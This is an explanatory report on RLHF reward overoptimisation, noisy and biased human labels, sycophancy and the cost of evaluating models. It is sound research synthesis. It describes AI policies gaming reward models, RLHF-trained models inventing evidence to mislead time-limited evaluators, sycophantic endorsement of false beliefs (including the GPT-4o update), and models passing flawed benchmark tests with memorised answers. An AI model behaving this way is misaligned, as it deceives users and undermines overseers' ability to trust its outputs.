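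Suppose one response in a million is nonsense that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. A policy that produces this response one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two responses. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a policy with that KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.11 points. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against rare, enormous errors. In best-of-n selection, the winners would also increasingly be ordinary responses with huge errors as n grows, and their quality would fall back towards the average.

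Kwa and colleagues proved that when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit. In contrast, their result for heavy-tailed error shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for thousands of random strings and model-written texts looked roughly normal, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model badly overrated, but the best they found scored only 1.9 points above an ordinary response. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible string, but heavy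 tails seem an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in these models.

Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting by score still fails. Quality is standard normal. Responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. The average quality of responses scoring above 1 is 0.74, but among those scoring above 3 it is only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because responses near the top of the middling range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold,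 but selection still cannot find the excellent responses.

Errors also tend to grow on unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, because none of the answers it was trained on was too long. This mistake doesn't matter at first, because lengthening the answers does improve them. But once the policy writes answers longer than those in the training data, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report that they had seen policies produce very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

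Noisy labels make this more likely, since they led Wu's reward models to rely more on length.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the whole rise and fall in response quality as a policy is optimised against a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without any noise. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

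One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model gave "A sponge" the highest score. Out of a hundred, its top choice was an answer about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge. Out of 30,000, its top choice was an answer about a pothole. The gold model, which served as the standard of truth, was also fallible, since it scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge.

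Averaged over many prompts, the results followed two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers quality. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

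Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when the developer chooses from about 1,400 responses. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak gain halves and comes at only about 12 responses. A developer who still chose from 1,400 would gain nothing.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise harder against them before quality fell. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimise more.

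More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. If randomly flipping labels has the same effect as shrinking the dataset, the threshold would rise to about 8,000 labels at a 25% error rate and 50,000 at 40%.

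A KL penalty did not improve the best achievable quality for a given distance. It made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. The result fits with Gao, Alon and Metzler's later finding that a stronger penalty did not protect DPO from noisy labels.

Fresh comparisons should help more. If the developer divides training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one, the reinforcement learning formula gains an extra term, β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. New labels correct the mistakes that the reward model makes as the policy starts to produce unfamiliar outputs, but they do not recover the part of the score lost to ordinary independent error.

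DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with DPO and similar methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for the exact formula.

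### Combining several reward models

The gold model's labels contained no noise, unlike human labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels wrong, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences.

They also tested whether several reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same labels, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance, so that a response lost points when the reward models disagreed about it.

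In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, combining five reward models improved final quality by about 30% over using one when the labels were clean, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation, because one model that greatly overrated a response could raise its average. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models prevented this.

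Under reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the team added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

Random errors affected each of the five models slightly differently, so disagreement between them was a sign that a high score might be a mistake. They disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. The variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the team optimised the plain average, but grew by only about 20% when the team penalised disagreement.

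This protection is limited because all five models learned from the same labels. If annotators consistently prefer flattery, for example, all five will probably reward it, leaving no disagreement to penalise. The experiment included only random label flips, and its reward models were small even by the standards of 2023.

### How far to optimise on noisy labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a simple formula for how the amount of data changes the curve. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for how far a developer should optimise. In their model, the KL divergence at which to stop grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping earlier gives up possible improvement, and going further risks overoptimisation.

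For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly log n − 1 when n is large. The rule therefore implies that the number of responses to choose from, n, should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory does not give the starting value of n, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

If random flips act like a smaller dataset, noise should lower this limit too. At a 25% error rate, the developer should choose from about a quarter as many responses, and at 40% from about one twenty-fifth as many. Aouad and colleagues did not test this directly. In their experiments, the square-root formula from the previous section fitted slightly less well when labels were noisy. For their smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% with clean ones.

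Research on verifiable rewards has found a similar tolerance for random error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with the original key. Alibaba's Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science. At 50%, Meta's Llama got worse, and so did Qwen on graph problems.

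A comparison between two responses is useless at a 50% error rate, but Qwen tolerated a 70% error rate in the answers it was trained on. This may be because a wrong answer to one problem teaches little that applies to the next, while correct answers keep rewarding the same sound methods. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising them.

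*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the effect of such errors from J, the share of correct responses that a check accepts minus the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Noise mainly slows training when J is positive, but training makes the model worse when J is negative. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. For preference comparisons with error rate e, the equivalent of J is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

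Real errors can depend on what the policy has learned, unlike the artificial noise. Suppose a set of unit tests accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, so that J starts at 0.6. If the policy learns to write incorrect programs that pass 95% of the time, J falls to −0.05. Training then favours incorrect programs, even though the tests have not changed.

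## What happens when evaluators' errors all lean the same way?

When evaluators share a mistake, more labels make the reward model predict their mistaken judgment with more confidence, and training then leads the policy to repeat the mistake more often.

In the goldfish poem example, 70% of annotators prefer the version padded with four flat lines to the better original. After 100 such comparisons, the padded poem's lead is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After 10,000, it is about 44. As comparisons accumulate, the learned score gap settles at log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, in favour of the padded poem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this limit by assuming that the developer knows exactly how often people would prefer each response to every other. The bias remains in the reward.

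Most shared errors are subtler. Evaluators judge quality honestly but slightly prefer responses with some feature, and even this can have large effects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a feature that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 points to its reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing that feature by e^(0.24/β). Suppose the feature is endorsing a user's mistake, the starting model does this 10% of the time, and its responses otherwise score equally. The trained model then endorses the mistake 15% of the time when β is 0.5, and 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

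### Length and confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that crowdworkers tend to score longer responses higher until the responses begin to repeat themselves. A policy can exploit that preference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model that had been trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The policy wrote longer answers of lower quality.

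Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of a confident tone by giving five chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The chatbots summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

| Tone of the responses | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
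|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive responses, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

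The researchers' figures are less certain than they look. They checked 300 responses across five kinds of instruction, so each tone had at most about 60, and they were testing their own hypothesis. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Responses that people rated as more assertive also scored higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although good responses may simply sound more assertive. In a separate test, refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than falsehoods.

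### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe how each pair of responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's views. A statistical model given only these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices it was tested on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

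Any one feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, the size of the effect in the example above. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features. Truthfulness also improved a response's chance of winning, so the two features could favor different responses.

Sharma and colleagues compared truthful and sycophantic responses to 266 common misconceptions. The test was severe because each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions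 got harder.

Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is modest and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how much responses agreed with users in three datasets. When one response agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

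In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was correct. Where the user was wrong, the datasets differed. On Arena, the preferred response to mistaken moral or interpersonal claims was more often the more agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge replies to their own questions, as Arena's users do, reward agreement more because they may hold the misconception that a good response would correct. The Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions and models.

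Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when agreement is justified because most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and apply this to users who are wrong. They also found sources of sycophancy that do not involve human labels. Placing a user's profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any further training.

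### When training makes sycophancy worse

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimisation increases sycophancy. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that endorse a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those responses, where r is the reward, and let m₀ be the same average over the responses that correct the user. Training changes the share of endorsing responses by

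p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

In the earlier example with β at 0.1, p is 0.1 and m₁ is eleven times m₀, so the share rises by 45 points. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. Because the exponential gives great weight to extreme scores, a few endorsing responses with very high rewards can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score higher on average.

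The strength of annotators' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose annotators prefer a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The agreeing response wins most of the comparisons, but the average log-odds favour the correction, and so does the learned reward.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-reward response from a larger number of responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This may explain why Sharma and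 colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2 grew during reinforcement learning, while best-of-n selection reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is β · log(m₁/m₀), which in the example is 0.24 points, equal to the annotators' bias. The developer would need to reliably detect both the false belief and the endorsement. A policy might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes by endorsing a belief through selective framing that the detector does not flag.

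### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

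The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 2. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.25 points if the thumbs reward has a 25% weight, but raises it by 0.2 points if that weight is 40%.

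OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

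The user trial of the update relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably had the same bias toward flattery as the new reward. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not that bias.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings.

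### Answers that people cannot check in time

Some errors lean the same way because evaluators lack the time to find the flaw. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit this. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on each of two tasks, then hired people to judge answers from before and after training. In the first task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program for a difficult problem. The 10 evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

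| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple unit tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In all three cases, approval rose but the answers were hardly more often correct. In one case, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. New labels usually help when a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, but new labels from these evaluators would have rewarded the misleading answers again.

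The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might argue for one choice and then switch to the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One answer cited fabricated figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

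The evaluators had not become lazier. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, and they still made more mistakes.

One objection is that three minutes is too short. Evaluators could not have read the whole passage, which takes about a quarter of an hour at a normal reading speed. Wen and colleagues took the limits from earlier studies and note that people who give crowdsourced feedback may spend only a minute. But graders with an hour for each comparison, like those in GDPval, might have caught many of these errors. The experiment did not vary the time allowed or the evaluators' skill.

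The programming result is weaker evidence about learned human preferences than the two reading results, because its training reward did not come from people. The team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward imitated how the students checked code, and its correlation with their verdicts (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation among the students' own verdicts (0.63).

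The models were also small, and larger ones might have won more approval by answering more questions correctly. But when the team trained the same kind of model on true correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was at least part of the cause.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

A capable model may already know the right answer when its label is wrong. Training might then bring out what the model knows instead of teaching it the evaluator's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of a human evaluator. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured

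gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The team also added a loss term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. This helped when the difference between the models was large. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

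The student did much worse on the task closest to human feedback, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, where it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, raised that share by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The result depends on how easily the student can learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers trained on science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and did hardly any better than the supervisor. When the same number of errors came from randomly flipped labels, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a flawed supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random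 errors and kept the systematic ones.

Random errors give a model no rule to learn, but errors that all lean the same way can. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that, if a model already has a good grasp of what people want, the intended behaviour will be the simplest explanation of its labels. But "agree with the user" and "write more" are also simple rules. Language models can easily detect length, tone and agreement, so they are likely to inherit evaluators' biases about these features.

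More labels do not help when the errors all lean the same way. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit its supervisor's labels should copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. In their experiments, when the student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the student should avoid too much training on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for its own statistical model, that training on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth.

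Human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small model. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but nobody had trained it to imitate GPT-2. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a more general way to predict which errors persist. The harmful ones involve distinctions that the strong model represents prominently and the weak model does not.

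### Allowing for what the evaluator could know

Developers can also estimate which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) applies this idea to weak supervisors, and warns that wrong labels given with high confidence can disrupt training when the new examples differ from the old ones. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* applies it to human annotators. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's answer is likely to match their actual values, given gaps in knowledge, limited time and other causes of error. In its tests, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than reward models trained with existing methods did.

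A simple adjustment of this kind would be

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(k · [r(A) − r(B)]),

where k is 1 if the annotator can judge the pair well and close to 0 if not. Suppose annotators split 52 to 48 over two long proofs. The ordinary formula gives a gap of only 0.08 points. If the developer knows that few annotators could follow the proofs and sets k to 0.1, the inferred gap is 0.8. The reward model no longer mistakes the annotators' uncertainty for evidence that the proofs are equal.

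This corrects for ignorance, but it makes a shared bias worse. If 60% of annotators choose the wrong proof because it is better written, setting k to 0.1 increases the mistaken gap from 0.4 points to 4. The formula would need another term for the appeal of good writing, and the votes cannot show how large that term should be, because annotators who are fooled by good writing would cast the same votes as those who rightly value it.

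To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some examples with trustworthy answers, such as the responses that Hosking and colleagues checked themselves. If every error the crowdworkers reported was real, an assertive response in which they found no factual errors still had about a 23% chance of containing one, compared with about 6% for a cautious response.

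## How do noise and cost limit the evaluation of finished models?

Showing that a new model is slightly better than the last one may require thousands of human judgements, and each judgement of professional work can take an expert more than an hour. Answer keys and checklists are cheaper to apply, but people have to write them, and the best models now often give correct answers to questions where the key is wrong.

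### An hour for each verdict

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. OpenAI released 220 of these tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average and often call for a spreadsheet, slide deck or formatted report.

Another expert in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The average comparison took over an hour. It took 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task, which the team values at $86 using median wages. That is about $47 an hour, and the team acknowledges that graders this experienced cost more.

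Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with a professional's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison takes an hour and costs $150, the price used earlier, testing one model costs about $297,000. OpenAI may have paid less, because a grader who ranks several pieces of work in one sitting produces several comparisons.

Graders could sometimes guess whose work they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If many graders disliked AI work or favoured one company's style, hiring more graders would not remove the bias.

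The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They called about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

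### What 71% agreement means in GDPval

Experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, but this is not the share of cases in which two graders gave the same verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂, agreement is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two graders score 1 for agreement if they pick the same winner and 0 if they pick opposite winners. If one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, they score 0.5. When two of three graders pick the same winner and the third calls a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 67%, although only one pair gave the same verdict.

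Agreement was highest on the weakest models, where chance alone produces the most agreement. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people who voted at random but chose GPT-4o at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins half its comparisons, they would agree only 50% of the time.

GPT-4o's low win rate also suggests that graders made fewer mistakes on its work. An agreement rate of 71% implies, by the usual conversion to accuracy, that each grader errs about 18% of the time. If graders reversed 18% of all verdicts at random, a model whose work was always worse would still win 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won fewer, so the errors were probably concentrated in comparisons between work of more similar quality.

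OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If errors are independent, these rates imply that the grader is about 74% accurate and an expert about 82%, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

### The price of a finding

Suppose an infallible judge would prefer a new model's work to the old model's 55% of the time. The developer doesn't know this and has to find out from a sample. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal, and detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. If m is the margin above 50%, the test needs about

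n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4m²) = 1.96 / m²

comparisons. In the bracket, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. A margin of 0.05 takes about 780 comparisons.

That assumes perfect graders. Random errors at rate e shrink the margin to 1 − 2e times its true size, just as they shrink preferences in training data. At an 18% error rate the factor is 0.64, so the observed margin falls from 5 points to 3.2, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 1,900. At $150 per comparison, the finding would cost $285,000, up from $117,000 with perfect graders.

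| True win rate | Comparisons with no errors | Comparisons with 18% errors | Cost with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 480 | $72,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,900 | $285,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 12,000 | $1.8 million |
| 51% | 19,600 | 47,900 | $7.2 million |

Detecting a 51% win rate would take one expert about 24 years of full-time work. Developers often release models that are only slightly better than the last version, and few can afford enough expert work to confirm such small gains.

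The table is also based on a new task for every comparison, but GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model reuse 220 tasks. When graders agree 71% of the time on evenly matched work, the correlation between their verdicts is about 2 × 0.71 − 1, or 0.42. Three opinions on one piece of work are therefore worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.42), or 1.6 independent ones. The 1,980 comparisons are worth about 1,080 independent ones, and fewer if a model tends to do equally well on all three attempts at a task. A test of that size can reliably detect a true win rate of about 57%, but not 55%.

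The same shrinkage makes the weaker side look better than it is. If graders reverse 18% of verdicts, a model that should beat professionals in 30% of comparisons will appear to win 37%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers who report tests of chemical and biological capabilities to state how much their human graders agreed, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether a 53% win rate is a real lead.

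### Rankings from public votes

Votes from the public are much cheaper. On Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes, so it can rank two models that have rarely met. On Arena's chess-like scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

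A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a head-to-head comparison, but a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of the time. Confirming a 10-point lead through head-to-head comparisons would take about 9,500 votes even if voters never made random errors, and confirming a 5-point lead would take about 38,000.

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes decide which ranks first. Suppose they have met 10,000 times and one has won 5,010. If eleven of its supporters had voted the other way, it would be behind, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 50. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Arena. Those votes were selected for their influence, and losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Still, models with such close scores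 are best treated as tied.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Arena let some large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. It also argued that these companies received more of the voting data, which could help them train models to do well on Arena. McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar selective testing might one day affect safety evaluations.

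Picking the highest-scoring of 27 versions of a model favors versions that were lucky in their votes. If all 27 were equally good and each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, the winner's score would on average be about 13 points too high.

Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for testing, and that they published scores only for versions that developers released. New votes after a release should correct for the luck that helped the winning version score highest. But a company that tests 27 versions also learns what Arena's visitors like, and the same kind of visitor will favor those qualities again when voting after the release. If visitors prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, the company can rise in the ranking by making its model more agreeable.

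### Errors in the answer key

In programming and science, an evaluator can run a model's code against tests or compare its answer with a reference answer. This saves grading time, but any mistake by the person who wrote the tests or reference answer affects every model's score.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding those with flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six software engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

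In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected correct programs that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

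The flawed problems made up about 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem except these would have scored about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Most of the remaining failures could therefore have come from the tests rather than the difficulty of the problems.

Models could pass some flawed tests by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from later release notes. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions.

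A model that has memorised a test's wrong reference answers can outrank a more accurate one. If 30% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time and never matches a wrong reference answer scores 66.5%. A model that is right on only 90% of the questions with correct reference answers, but has memorised half of the wrong ones, scores 78%.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249 broken. In a separate review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken.

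Some of these errors raise models' scores. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was inadequate testing, which lets incomplete solutions pass. Leading models scored 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

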